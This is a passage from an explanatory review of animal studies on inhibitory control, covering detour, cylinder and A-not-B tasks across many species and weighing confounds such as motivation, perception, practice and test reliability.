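Bray and colleagues used tail wagging to measure arousal. Before the test, pet dogs wagged about 70 times a minute and assistance dogs about 36, which fits the idea that pets started closer to the top of the curve. But during the test, the two groups wagged at nearly the same rates, 92 to 97 times a minute in the calm trials and 122 to 125 in the excited ones. If performance depended only on the arousal that wagging measures, the excited voice should have affected both groups in the same way. Either wagging doesn't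 capture everything that affects performance, or the two groups do best at different levels of arousal, perhaps because of their training. When the researchers ignored the groups and sorted the dogs by how much they wagged beforehand, the results went in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

A dog can also become more aroused without wanting the treat more. An excited voice may make a dog keener on the food, keener on the person, or more agitated, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Bray and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which unhandled puppies, which were easily agitated, ran nose first into a barrier more often than their handled littermates. The unhandled puppies need not have been hungrier for this to happen.

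The dog study, like the pheasant studies, left out animals that did not respond. The researchers dropped a dog if it would not eat food placed in front of it within 30 seconds, or if it too often failed to move within 20 seconds. Ten of the 40 pet dogs did not finish, compared with one of the 77 assistance dogs. The pet dogs in the results may therefore have been more motivated than pet dogs in general.

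### Pointing at the smaller pile

In a 1995 experiment, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson found that chimpanzees that plainly wanted food got less of it as a result. A chimpanzee chose between two dishes with different numbers of sweets. The dish it pointed at went to another chimpanzee, and the first chimpanzee received the other dish. To get the larger pile, it had to point at the smaller one, but the chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger.

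These chimpanzees had already learned what Arabic numerals stood for. When Boysen and Berntson replaced the sweets with numerals, the chimpanzees began to choose the smaller number and received the larger reward. They were still rewarded with the same sweets, so they had no reason to want them less, and their success shows that they could apply the rule. They had failed earlier because they could see the sweets, much as subjects that can get around an opaque wall fail when they can see the goal through a clear one.

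Nothing blocks the chimpanzee's path here, so this is not a detour test. The errors may also have lasted so long because they were rewarded. A chimpanzee that pointed at the larger pile still received the sweets in the smaller one. In contrast, an animal that bumps into a cylinder gets no food for it, and in Hull's model this lack of reward weakens the direct response.

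## Comparing species, and whether the tasks measure one ability

Most of the experiments described so far compare animals within one species. Comparing species makes a failed detour harder to interpret, because species differ in appetite, eyesight and limbs as well as in inhibitory control. If lemurs bump into a tube more often than chimpanzees do, they may have weaker inhibitory control, be keener on the food, or be worse at reaching around objects. Anyone who ranks species by their scores has to assume that the other differences matter little or that the procedure has removed them.

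Evan MacLean and many colleagues published the best-known ranking of species in *The evolution of self-control* (2014). Beran criticised the study's use of the term "self-control".

### Thirty-six species and two tasks

MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, wolves, elephants and a few rodents and birds. In the cylinder task, which 439 animals of 32 species took, each animal first had to take food correctly from an opaque tube on four trials out of five. It then had ten trials with a transparent tube, and its score was the share of those trials it completed without an error.

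The A-not-B task, taken by 344 animals of 27 species, used three cups and only one test trial, so each animal either passed or failed. A species' score was the share of its members that passed. Judging from the totals, 23 species and 216 animals did both tasks.

Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other. The correlation was 0.53, so scores on one task account for about 28% (0.53 squared) of the variation in scores on the other.

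Absolute brain volume (brain size not adjusted for body size) best predicted a species' performance. It explained 43% of the variance between species on the cylinder task and 60% on a combined score from both tasks. Social group size was not a strong predictor. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better.

Loyant and colleagues summarise the reasoning behind both results. A larger brain has more neurons, so new areas that serve inhibition could develop. An animal that can drop a habitual response may find new foods, or better ways to get the foods it already eats.

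MacLean and colleagues knew that a low score could have other causes, and they relied on the entry criteria to rule them out. An animal that takes food from the end of an opaque tube four times out of five evidently wants the food, perceives the tube well enough to find the opening, and can make the movement. If it then bumps into a clear tube, they argued, the likely reason is that it cannot hold back.

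This argument deals fairly well with weak motivation but less well with strong motivation, because the animal is drawn by the sight of food only when the tube is transparent. Performance on the opaque tube also doesn't show whether the animal can tell that clear plastic is solid.

The entry criterion for the A-not-B task is weaker still. An animal can repeatedly find food under cup A by returning to where it last ate, without following the experimenter's hand. It has to follow the hand only on the test trial, and the earlier trials don't show that it can.

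### The Asian elephant

The Asian elephant has by far the largest brain of the species compared, around ten times the size of a great ape's, but it had the lowest score on the A-not-B task. Brain volume explains 4% of the variance in A-not-B scores with the elephant in the analysis and 55% without it.

One species out of 27 can make this much difference because its brain size is so far from the others'. In an invented example, four species have brain sizes of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some scale and score 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, so brain size explains all of the variance in their scores. If we add a fifth species with a brain size of 5 and a score of zero, that share falls to less than 1%.

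The elephants did not do the cylinder task, so they have no effect on the 43%. A score that combines both tasks would presumably leave them out too. If so, the highest figure, 60%, was calculated without the worst exception.

Leaving the elephant out is reasonable only if there is a reason to distrust its score besides its spoiling the trend. One reason is the small sample. Loyant and colleagues list the score as 0% from five elephants, although MacLean and colleagues report testing at least six animals of every species. If five elephants picked at random among three cups, all five would miss the right one about 13% of the time. So the elephants may have been guessing, in which case their score doesn't necessarily show poor inhibitory control.

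Loyant and colleagues describe a way to separate the two kinds of error by looking at how often animals choose a cup that has never held food. An animal that cannot drop its old response should go to cup A, while one that has lost track of the food should go to the unused cup about as often as to A.

The task may also suit elephants badly. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, point out that elephants rely more on smell, hearing and touch than on sight, and that earlier studies found they do not follow human pointing. A test that requires an animal to watch a person move food may therefore measure something other than inhibitory control. Smell may not have helped much either, since cup A could still have smelled of the food it had held.

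Hope and colleagues gave 16 elephants, aged 4 to 60, a detour test designed for a trunk. They fixed a box 40 cm across to a tree at the elephant's eye level. The box had one open side and a piece of fruit attached inside. Each elephant had four trials with an opaque box, then four with a transparent box that had small holes in the front, so the elephant could see and smell the fruit straight ahead. The researchers measured the time from the elephant's first touch of the box until its trunk entered the opening.

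The elephants took about 1.5 seconds on the last opaque trial and 1.2 seconds on the first transparent one, a difference well within chance. Hope and colleagues suggest that the elephants may be very good at holding back a direct reach, or that the clear box may not have tempted them to make one. The second explanation seems quite possible for an animal that depends less on sight, and if it is right, this part of the experiment reveals little about inhibitory control.

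The researchers then turned the box so the opening faced a new way. The elephants needed about 2.2 seconds after four trials with one orientation, and 8.2 seconds on the first trial after a change. They became faster again over the next few trials. Hope and colleagues take this as evidence that the elephants had formed a strong habit and then overcame it. But an elephant might also take longer because it has to search for an opening in an unfamiliar place. Recording how often the trunk went first to the old position would help decide between these explanations.

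Under either explanation, the delay may help account for the elephants' zero score on the A-not-B task, in which the first choice is final. At the box, the elephants had time to correct themselves, and after the first practice trial every elephant found the opening within a minute on every trial. An animal that corrects itself after a few seconds of trying the wrong thing would fail the A-not-B task but pass the box task.

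The new experiment gives good reason to doubt that elephants have exceptionally poor inhibitory control. But it measured time, not the share of correct trials, so its results cannot replace the score of zero in MacLean and colleagues' analysis.

### Crows, parrots and guppies

MacLean and colleagues tested few birds, and later results from birds soon weakened the link with brain volume further. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) found no clear difference between these three species and great apes on the cylinder task, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. "Motor self-regulation" is the paper's term for stopping an unproductive movement, the simplest form of inhibitory control.

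The ravens made no errors, and Loyant and colleagues put the average for great apes close to the maximum. When two species both score near 100%, the test is too easy to show whether one has more of the ability. The result is therefore weak evidence that ravens equal apes, but much better evidence that an animal doesn't need a brain as large as an ape's to do well on this test.

*High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports that great tits, which weigh about 20 grams, performed well on the same task.

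The corvid researchers found that brain volume still predicted performance among birds alone. Absolute volume may therefore be a fair guide among related species but a poor one between birds and mammals, possibly because birds have more neurons per gram of brain. If performance depends on the number of neurons in the pallium (the region that in mammals includes the cortex), volume would be a usable substitute only among animals with similar neuron density.

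Parrots make this explanation less convincing. They have many pallial neurons, and according to *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017), they rank with great apes and corvids among the best animals at turning down a small immediate reward for a larger later one. Yet the four parrot species in that study did much worse than the corvids on the cylinder task and improved a great deal over the trials.

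Either parrots are bad at stopping a movement, and having many neurons isn't enough for good control, or the cylinder task measures that skill badly. The parrots' improvement makes the second explanation more plausible, because it suggests that scores depend partly on how quickly a bird learns about the tube. But a parrot with weak control could also improve as its direct reaches go unrewarded.

*Inhibitory control in teleost fish* (Lucon-Xiccato, 2024) describes tests of guppies, whose brains weigh a few milligrams. The cylinder task can take up to 20 days per fish, including training with an opaque cylinder. In the barrier task, the goal is usually a group of other guppies behind a clear wall, because a fish in an unfamiliar tank is attracted to them. Lucon-Xiccato expects more sociable fish to find this detour harder, so strong motivation could again make a subject look less able.

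In the cylinder task, guppies entered the tube correctly on about 58% of trials. For the same task, Loyant and colleagues report averages of 73% for dogs, 80% for other carnivores, and 66% for mammals that are neither carnivores nor primates. The guppies' success rate is thus close to that of many mammals.

The comparison is rough, however, because fish may get about 50 trials with the clear tube, while MacLean and colleagues gave their animals ten. A fish that starts badly has many more trials to improve its average. But even if guppies would score well below 58% over ten trials, that could still be better than brain volume alone predicts, which is almost no success.

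A larger brain might still help within a species. Loyant and colleagues cite a study in which guppies with a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, did better on a detour task. They also cite a study of about 7,000 dogs that linked brain size to inhibitory control, though the dogs had to leave forbidden food alone rather than make a detour.

The link between brain size and performance that MacLean and colleagues reported in *The evolution of self-control* looks more secure for monkeys and apes than for other animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of their data, found the link significant among anthropoids (monkeys and apes) but not among other mammals (p = 0.71). On the A-not-B task, the 14 anthropoid species scored well above the 33% expected from guessing among three cups, and no other group did significantly better than chance. The paper concludes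 that only anthropoids can inhibit a prepotent response.

This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of task, since ravens and dogs do hold back a direct reach on most cylinder trials. The A-not-B data also include only six species of prosimian (lemurs and their relatives), three of bird and one of rodent, so they could easily miss an ability that some of these animals have. Whether the animals' errors were failures of inhibition depends on how many cups they were choosing between. If they were choosing among all three, an animal scoring near 33% may have been guessing rather than failing to resist cup A. If they ignored the middle cup, guessing would give 50%, and according to the reanalysis the low scores would then suggest that non-primates kept returning to cup A.

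### Wolves and dogs change places

If the cylinder task and the barrier task measure the same ability, a group that does better on one should usually do better on the other. Marshall-Pescini, Virányi and Range (2015) tested this in *The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* with wolves and mixed-breed dogs raised and kept in the same way at one research centre.

There were reasons to expect either wolves or dogs to do better. Wolves hunt large prey and raise pups together, which should favor animals that can hold back and coordinate with others. But people may have bred dogs for a calmer temperament, which should also help.

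In the barrier task, the researchers dropped a dead chick behind the point of a V-shaped wire fence with sides three metres long. Each animal had three trials of up to a minute. In the second trial, the researchers opened small doors in the fence so that the animal could go straight to the food.

| | Wolves | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, doors closed: time to reach food | 22.4 s | 34.1 s |
| Trial 1: time spent at the fence near the food | 10.0 s | 19.1 s |
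| Trial 2, doors open: time to reach food | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Trial 3, doors closed: time to reach food | 9.7 s | 32.6 s |
| Trial 3: time spent at the fence near the food | 4.9 s | 17.6 s |

The wolves were faster in both trials that required a detour, and only the wolves improved from the first trial to the third. In the trial with open doors, the dogs reached the food about as quickly as the wolves, so weak motivation does not explain their slower detours.

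The wolves did significantly worse than the dogs on the cylinder task, although the two groups had needed similar amounts of practice with the opaque tube. According to Loyant and colleagues, individual animals' scores on the two tasks did not correlate.

The wolves did better than the dogs at the fence but worse on the cylinder, so at least one of the tasks must measure something besides inhibitory control. In the trial with open doors, all the dogs took the short cut, but four wolves went the long way round again. These wolves may have been quick to learn a route and slow to abandon it, which would help them at the fence even if they were no better than the dogs at turning away from food. Speed of learning a route does not explain why the wolves did worse on the cylinder, though, and the researchers found no sign that they learned the opaque version more slowly.

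Great apes provide further evidence against a single ability. They score near the maximum on the cylinder task but scored only 24% on the swing-door task, although both require the animal to stop reaching straight for visible food. Spider monkeys, long-tailed macaques and brown capuchins never succeeded on the swing-door task. These results do not show that the tasks measure different abilities, because one may require more of the same ability than the other. But a species can appear excellent or very poor at inhibitory control depending on the task.

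### Comparing individuals

A better test is whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on another. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same supposed ability convergent validity. MacLean and colleagues made this check possible by publishing each animal's results as *Individual level data from the cylinder and A not B tasks*.

According to Loyant and colleagues, Christoph Völter and others reanalysed these data and found no correlation between individuals' scores on the two tasks. They also reanalysed a separate data set in which three primate species took four inhibition tasks. The only two significant correlations were between the A-not-B task and a variant of the cylinder task, in two of the three species.

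Four tasks can be paired in six ways, so three species give up to 18 correlations, and about one of those would be significant by chance. The two significant correlations found are hardly more than that. But both involved the same pair of tasks, which would rarely happen by chance, so those tasks may be weakly related.

Several studies of dogs have also found no significant correlations among the barrier, cylinder and A-not-B tasks. Pheasants that did well on the cylinder task did not reliably do well on a barrier task.

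The strongest evidence that the tasks measure one ability comes from a later study by MacLean and others, who gave 552 dogs a large battery of cognitive tasks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could produce the correlations among many scores. The cylinder task and two detour tasks loaded positively on the same factor, which means that dogs that scored high on one tended to score high on the others.

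However, all three tasks required a dog to go round something to reach a reward, so the factor may not be inhibitory control. It could reflect how well a dog understands barriers, how it moves around them, or how much it wants the reward. Loyant and colleagues regard this as a general problem with such batteries, since tasks that all demand attention, for example, will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. They recommend choosing tasks that differ as much as possible in everything except the ability under study.

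This objection applies less to a study of dogs that found a correlation between the A-not-B task and a go/no-go task. In a go/no-go task, the subject must respond to one signal and not to another, with no obstacle to get round. Lucon-Xiccato describes a similar comparison in fish. In his laboratory's tube task, live prey is sealed in a glass tube and researchers measure how quickly the fish stops attacking it. The results resembled those from the cylinder task, though both tasks involve food behind a clear surface.

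Research on people gives some support to both sides. A large analysis of more than 33,000 adults found moderate agreement among measures of inhibition. An earlier study by Naomi Friedman and Akira Miyake found that the ability to stop a dominant response and the ability to ignore distractions were closely related, but that neither was related to the ability to keep old, no longer relevant material from interfering with memory. These results suggest that inhibition may be several abilities, some of them closely related. The cylinder task, which requires suppressing a direct reach, and the A-not-B task, which requires suppressing a learned response, need not measure the same one.

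### Why unreliable tests hide correlations

The reanalysis and the dog studies are good evidence against a single ability only if the animals' scores are reliable. Scores are reliable to the extent that differences between them come from lasting differences between animals and not from chance. Researchers usually estimate reliability by retesting the same animals and checking whether they keep their rank.

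In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8 and both tests have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation will be 0.72. If both tests have a reliability of 0.25, it will be only 0.2.

Values as low as 0.25 do occur. Hope and colleagues estimated how consistent the elephants were in the time they took to find the opening of the transparent box. The result was 0.26 in the first two sessions, 0.08 in the third, and zero in the fourth, when the opening moved on every trial. Timing the elephants did not produce consistent scores, although Loyant and colleagues suggest that a continuous measure such as time may be more repeatable than pass or fail.

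Other studies have found mixed evidence that individuals perform consistently over time on the cylinder task and similar ones. Australian magpies tested as juveniles performed similarly as adults. Loyant and colleagues cite an earlier study of North Island robins in which cylinder-task scores were not repeatable after a year, but McCallum and Shaw later found moderate consistency in the same species.

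Scores on the A-not-B task are especially unreliable because MacLean and colleagues gave each animal a single test trial. Suppose members of one species differ moderately in ability, with chances of passing spread evenly from 30% to 70%. A single pass or fail would then be mostly luck, with a reliability of about 0.05. Ten trials of the cylinder task, with the same range of ability, would have a reliability of 0.36. Even if each animal's ability were the same on both tasks, the scores would correlate at only about 0.14.

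A study would need about 350 animals to have a good chance of detecting a correlation this small. The median sample in the studies that Loyant and colleagues reviewed was 12 animals, and for great apes it was 7. With 12 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, while with 552 dogs, 0.08 is enough. The large dog study and the small studies could therefore give different answers even if scores were equally weakly correlated in all of them.

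For this reason, Loyant and colleagues think it is too early to conclude from the lack of correlation between tasks that inhibitory control consists of several separate abilities. The lack of correlation doesn't support a single ability either. A correlation near zero between two unreliable tests is very weak evidence about whether the underlying abilities are related.

### How species can agree when individuals do not

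The correlation of 0.53 across species can be genuine even though there is none among individuals, partly because species scores are averages. The A-not-B data include about 13 animals per species, with one trial each. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across species, an average over 13 animals would have a reliability of about 0.87. The task can therefore measure a species fairly well even if it is nearly useless for ranking animals within that species.

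Individuals within a species may also differ too little for a correlation to appear. If nearly every chimpanzee passes both tasks, researchers can't tell whether the chimpanzees that do better on one also do better on the other.

The correlation across species may also come from something other than inhibitory control. Loyant and colleagues suggest that tasks in which an animal follows a hand and reaches for food may come more naturally to social primates that forage with their hands than to animals that use a mouth or beak. Having hands could raise a species' scores on both tasks without making some members better than others on both, since all of them have hands. New Caledonian crows that had learned to follow food in a person's hand did better on the A-not-B task, which suggests that tracking the hand is part of what the task measures.

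Brain volume has the same problem. Monkeys and apes tend to have larger brains than lemurs, rodents and birds, but also better close vision and more skilful hands than most of those animals. MacLean and colleagues accounted for relatedness between species in their regressions, so a dozen similar monkey species don't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. But this doesn't separate brain size from other traits that change along with it. Even if both tests were perfectly reliable, they wouldn't show which of these traits produced the high scores.

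### What a sound test would need

Loyant and colleagues conclude that researchers have too often assumed, without checking, that these tasks measure inhibitory control. They recommend establishing three things in order.

Researchers should first define the response the animal has to hold back and show that the task produces a characteristic pattern of errors. In the cylinder task, for example, errors should be reaches at the wall near the food rather than random pokes at the tube. Errors should also become more common when the temptation is stronger, such as when the reward is more valuable or easier to see. Hope and colleagues followed this advice when they compared the elephants' last opaque trial with their first transparent one. They found no difference, which led them to question whether the box had tempted the elephants at all.

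The second step is to test the same animals again. Loyant and colleagues note that primate studies have commonly waited two weeks between tests, but that nobody has properly justified any particular interval. The animals may remember the first test if the gap is too short, or may have changed if it is too long. The third step, which makes sense only if the scores are repeatable, is to compare them with scores on other inhibition tasks and to measure attention or memory separately, since these might explain any agreement between the tasks.

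The second step, running more trials, makes a score more reliable, but it also gives the animal more chances to learn how the apparatus works. The parrots' scores rose over the trials, and an animal that has learned to go straight to the end of a clear tube may no longer be tempted to reach through the wall. Its later results would then be highly consistent, but they would measure what it had learned about the tube rather than its ability to hold back.

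## Experience, perception and the body

An animal can fail a detour test even if it wants the food and is good at holding back. It may never have come across clear plastic and so not know that it is solid. It may not watch a person's hand closely enough to notice where the food went. It may be a bird that would normally fly over a fence but now has to walk round one. These all count here as gaps in ability, but the error score looks much the same whichever one caused it.

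### Does the animal know that clear plastic is solid?

Animals rarely meet transparent barriers in nature, and practice with an opaque tube cannot teach them that a transparent barrier is solid.

In response to this worry about their 36-species comparison, MacLean and colleagues argued that an animal that did not know the wall was solid could find out by touching it during its ten trials with the transparent tube. They also found that earlier experience of cognitive tests did not predict animals' scores.

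If one touch is enough to teach an animal that clear plastic is solid, an animal whose only problem was ignorance would bump the tube once, get the other nine trials right and score 90%. Many species scored below 50%, according to Langbein (2018), in *Motor self-regulation in goats (Capra aegagrus hircus) in a detour-reaching task*, so this kind of ignorance cannot explain their results. But if an animal needs five or six bumps to learn about clear plastic, ignorance could explain a good deal of the failure. A rise in scores over the ten trials would be evidence of such learning, but Langbein notes that MacLean and colleagues did not report data on this.

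The point about earlier tests is weaker, because "experience of cognitive tests" is a poor stand-in for experience of transparent objects. A monkey may have spent years on memory tests without ever encountering a clear tube.

Langbein's own goats are useful evidence here because they were familiar with transparent surfaces. They had encountered some in an earlier maze test, and they waited behind a transparent door for ten seconds before each trial. Langbein gave 20 of them a cylinder task very close to MacLean and colleagues' version. Each goat first had to take a piece of dry pasta from the opaque tube six times in a row, which all but one managed within 12 trials. Each goat then had ten trials with the clear tube.

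The goats avoided touching the tube wall near the food on 62.5% of trials, with no improvement over the ten trials. Nine goats succeeded on at least seven trials, while the other eleven touched the wall on about half of theirs. In most failed trials, the goat set off towards an open end, changed direction, briefly touched the wall in front of the pasta, and then went round and ate it. Contact averaged 1.28 seconds. A goat that mistook the wall for empty air would presumably have walked straight at the food from the start, so the change of direction looks much more like attraction to the visible food. Extreme hunger is an unlikely cause because the goats always had hay available.

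One complication is that the transparent door lifted at the end of every wait, so a goat may have learned that clear walls go away, which would not have helped it with the tube. Another is that the goats were wary of the new tube. They took an average of 34 seconds to reach the pasta on the first transparent trial but less than 10 seconds from the fourth trial on. Langbein points out that a cautious animal might inspect the outside of the tube before reaching in, which could look like an error. But if caution were the main cause of the errors, they should have fallen as the goats became less wary, and they didn't.

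A more direct test is to give only some animals experience of transparency beforehand. Urhan, Mårdberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Blue tits are outperformed by great tits*, with 33 wild-caught blue tits in three groups of eleven. For three days, one group had a transparent wall in the home cage, another had an empty transparent cylinder slightly narrower than the test cylinder, and the third had neither. Every bird then had training with an opaque cylinder, followed by ten trials with the clear one. The researchers combined the results with those of 33 great tits they had previously tested in the same way.

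Great tits succeeded on 68% of trials and blue tits on 52%. Among the great tits, those that had lived with a cylinder did significantly better than those with no such experience. Based on the published odds ratios, the success rate was around 80% for the cylinder group and a little over 60% for the other two groups. Blue tits succeeded on about 50% to 56% of trials, whatever had been in their cages.

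In this experiment, great tits that had spent three days with a transparent wall did no better than those that had seen nothing transparent. If great tits fail because they don't know that see-through things are solid, the wall should have helped. The cylinder group must have learned something narrower, such as where a clear tube opens, or perhaps had just got used to the object. It is less certain that the two species differ in how much they gain from experience. The test for a difference was not significant (p = 0.16), and with eleven birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit in blue tits.

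Other evidence suggests that general familiarity with glass matters little. Laboratory fish spend their lives in glass tanks, which might explain why guppies do surprisingly well on the cylinder task. Lucon-Xiccato describes an experiment in which researchers raised guppies in ordinary tanks, tanks with opaque walls, or tanks with transparent obstacles, and the three groups scored alike.

MacLean and colleagues have the stronger argument on this question. Not knowing that clear plastic is solid probably explains some first-trial errors but not most of the later ones. But three days with an empty tube raised great tits' scores by about 20 percentage points, which is more than many of the species differences that researchers have tried to explain by brain size.

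### Practice with the task

Repeated testing put Diamond's infants two to four weeks ahead on the transparent box, and Kabadayi and colleagues report a similar finding in ravens. They conclude that success depends on experience with the barrier and better coordination as well as a maturing ability to inhibit. Infants normally master the box between 7½ and 12 months, and the gain from repeated testing is between a tenth and a fifth of that period, so most of the change happens without practice.

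Practice may make the subject better at holding back. It may also lead to response learning, in which the subject learns a fixed movement, such as "go left", that brings food however strongly the food attracts it. In most cylinder and barrier tasks the food is in the same place on every trial, so a fixed movement would work well.

In *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, Van Horik and colleagues tried to separate response learning from inhibitory control. They hatched 126 pheasant chicks on the same day and, when the birds were about a month old, gave each one five trials with an opaque cylinder and then two with a transparent one. The birds pecked the opaque cylinder an average of 0.6 times on the last opaque trial and the transparent cylinder an average of 31 times on the first transparent trial. On the second transparent trial they pecked about 26%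 less.

The birds then had ten training trials with a flat transparent barrier that had mealworms behind it. For 37 birds, the barrier always stood on the same side of the test chamber, so the same movement always worked, while for the other 25 it alternated between left and right. The day after training ended, every bird had one more trial with the transparent cylinder.

| | Barrier stayed put | Barrier moved |
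|---|---|---|
| Birds | 37 | 25 |
| Pecks at the barrier during training | Fewer | More |
| Change in pecks at the cylinder after training | 58% fewer | 4% more |

Both groups had ten trials with a clear barrier, and the birds whose barrier moved pecked it more often, so they had at least as much opportunity to learn that clear plastic is solid. Yet they pecked the cylinder as much afterwards as before, which is further evidence that knowing about clear plastic is not enough. The result also weakens the claim that the cylinder task measures only inhibitory control, because the two groups performed very differently after the same number of trials, and the only planned difference between them was whether the barrier moved.

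It is much less clear that the birds had learned a fixed movement. The cylinder stood in the middle of the chamber and was open at both ends, so a habit of going left round a barrier would have had to carry over to a differently shaped object in a different place. Van Horik and colleagues suggest that later studies compare which end of the cylinder birds use before and after training. A trial with the clear panel removed also gave evidence against a fixed movement, because most birds walked straight between the posts to the food, and the few that still went round improved no more on the cylinder than the others.

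The groups may also have differed from the outset. Birds with the moving barrier already pecked more on the first training trial, before the barrier had moved. Van Horik and colleagues accept that chance may have put more of the persistent peckers in that group. Every group was trained, so the experiment can't show how much the birds would have improved over those few days without training. The analysis includes only 62 of the 126 chicks, because the researchers required each bird to get the worm on every trial of every task. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that consistent practice at one transparent obstacle can reduce errors at another, but little evidence about why.

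Transfer between obstacles may also contribute to differences between species. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that parrots did badly on the cylinder task, but notes that the birds had only a few trials with the opaque tube, as is usual. A parrot may quickly learn to take food from an opaque tube yet need more practice before it applies the same solution to a clear one. In marmosets, this transfer and inhibition depend on different brain regions. The near-perfect scores of apes and corvids could therefore come from strong inhibition, good transfer, or both.

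Dogs and cats differ in what they gain from practice at getting round a see-through mesh fence. *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* (2022) reports a test of 53 pet cats and 38 small dogs of similar size. Each animal started one metre from the point of a V-shaped fence with 1.5-metre sides, and the food lay in the corner inside the V. Owners had withheld food for five hours, and each animal had three trials of up to a minute. In some groups, before the second and third trials, the experimenter moved the red dot of a laser pointer either along the route round the fence or straight to the food.

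The dogs reached the food faster than the cats, and only the dogs got faster from trial to trial. The dogs tended to go round the side that had worked before, whereas the cats chose a side regardless of earlier success. The laser dot made no difference to either species.

The researchers suggest that the detour is harder for dogs, so dogs depend more on what has worked. That is difficult to reconcile with the dogs being faster. A simpler explanation is that the cats were in less of a hurry. The researchers mention that cats tend to lose interest when trials repeat, which is one reason they ran only three. An animal with little interest in the food has little reason to find a quicker way to it. The researchers also tested the cats at home and the dogs in a laboratory. Cats that did not speed up may have learned nothing, or they may have learned the way round and walked it at their own pace.

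### When practice gets in the way

Repeating a detour many times can make an animal worse at finding the best path. Thorndike let chickens use a detour 75 to 80 times and then opened a shorter way, which they tended to ignore, according to Kabadayi and colleagues. Van Horik's pheasants had made only ten detours when the clear panel was removed, and most then took the direct path (26 of 37 birds in the stationary-barrier group and 23 of 25 in the other group). A larger share of the stationary-barrier group still went round the missing panel, as expected if a constant route forms a habit, but only 13 birds did so across both groups, and the difference could be chance.

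Dogs also have difficulty using a shortcut after several trials of taking a detour, especially if they learned the detour by watching a person. A chicken or dog that takes the detour is clearly motivated, because it gets the food every time. But an observer who saw only the trial with the new opening might conclude that the animal was too unintelligent or too unmotivated to use it.

The interference also works in the other direction. Dogs do worse at the detour if experimenters first leave an opening in the barrier and then close it, and squirrel monkeys have similar trouble. But dingoes went round just as efficiently after the opening was closed.

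Raoult, Osthaus and colleagues (2021), in *Goats show higher behavioural flexibility than sheep in a spatial detour task*, measured how long such a habit lasts. They had 21 goats and 28 sheep walk through a gap at one end of a straight barrier. After one to four trials, they moved the gap to the other end and gave each animal four more trials. As in the A-not-B task, the animal had to drop a route that had just worked.

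Goats and sheep both made more mistakes when the gap moved, but the goats recovered by the second trial with the new gap and the sheep only by the fourth. Raoult and colleagues suggest that goats adjusted faster because they browse on shrubs and other patchy food, and so may need to change plans more often than sheep, which graze on grass. That is plausible, but the two species differ in many ways, and one comparison cannot show which difference matters. The results do show that a delay of a few trials is normal even in animals that soon get it right, so a sheep given only one or two trials after the change would have been wrongly recorded as unable to adjust.

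### Following a hand

On the A-not-B task, the animal has to perceive the movement of the experimenter's hand. New Caledonian crows did better on this task after learning to follow a hand (Jelbert, Taylor and Gray, 2016). The paper on pheasants and response learning lists these crows among the animals that performed about as well as apes once experimenters changed details of the procedure.

Before training, a crow that ignores the hand knows only that the food has always been under cup A, so looking there again is sensible and the crow has no competing response to hold back. Training it to watch the hand gives it a reason to choose B. Because this training doesn't give the crow practice in resisting a habit, weak inhibition cannot have been the whole reason for the earlier errors. But the crow also got food for following the hand during training, which may have made the hand a strong enough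 cue to draw it to B whatever its inhibitory control. The result is a good reason to distrust low scores on this task from animals that do not naturally watch hands, but a weaker reason to think that trained crows match apes in inhibitory control.

Langbein writes that A-not-B scores also depend on the number of containers, how fast the experimenter moves, and how easy the containers are to tell apart.

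### Bars, barriers and stop signals

Dewulf, Garcia-Co and colleagues (2025), in *Do ecological valid stop signals aid detour performance?*, argue that stopping an action involves detecting a signal to stop, choosing whether to stop or go, and then carrying out the choice. In a detour test, the barrier is the stop signal. An animal that is slow to detect the barrier will run into it even if the later steps work perfectly.

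The best-known evidence for this is the trouble that chickens have with vertical bars. Regolin and colleagues found it in two-day-old chicks, tested in groups of three, with 34 groups for each type of barrier. The vertical and horizontal bars both hid about 20% of the view. When they varied how much of the goal was hidden, the results did not fit the idea that a walking bird sees the goal better between upright bars. They then suggested that upright bars look passable to birds of this family because these birds live among tall grass and twigs, which they can push through.

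Zucca and colleagues extended the idea to quails, gulls and canaries. Quails chose the correct way around the barrier less often when the bars were vertical, as expected from the chick result, but gulls took longer when the bars were horizontal. Their explanation was that young gulls grow up among the upright plants of sand dunes, which are too dense to walk through, and so treat vertical things as obstacles.

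Dewulf and colleagues point out that this evidence was thin, with 18 quails for each type of barrier and only five gulls. The quails differed only in accuracy and the gulls only in speed. Using two measures for each species makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance, and it is easy to think of a habitat that would explain whichever difference turns up.

Dewulf and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of horizontal and vertical bars with 60 chickens, 60 herring gulls, 60 canaries and 58 quails. Each bird had three trials with each type of bar, with food behind a straight barrier. They scaled the barrier and test box to the size of each species. They also timed each bird at an opaque barrier beforehand to measure its readiness to take part, and adjusted the results for it. They published their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. They predicted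 that chickens and quails would do better with horizontal bars, gulls would do better with vertical ones, and canaries would show no difference.

The birds did not perform better when the bars ran in the direction that suited their species' habitat. Over the three trials, all four species spent less time trying to get through the barrier, and all except the gulls reached the food sooner.

The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a small difference of the predicted kind, so this null result is better evidence than the earlier positive ones, at least for birds walking round a fence to get food. It does not quite refute them, because the earlier birds were mostly trying to reach companions or their own reflection, in more complicated boxes, and the chicks were only two days old. The result also leaves open whether a more visible barrier helps a bird to stop, since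 both barriers had plainly visible bars. The study did not compare clear plastic with and without markings, as the water-pool experiment with mice did.

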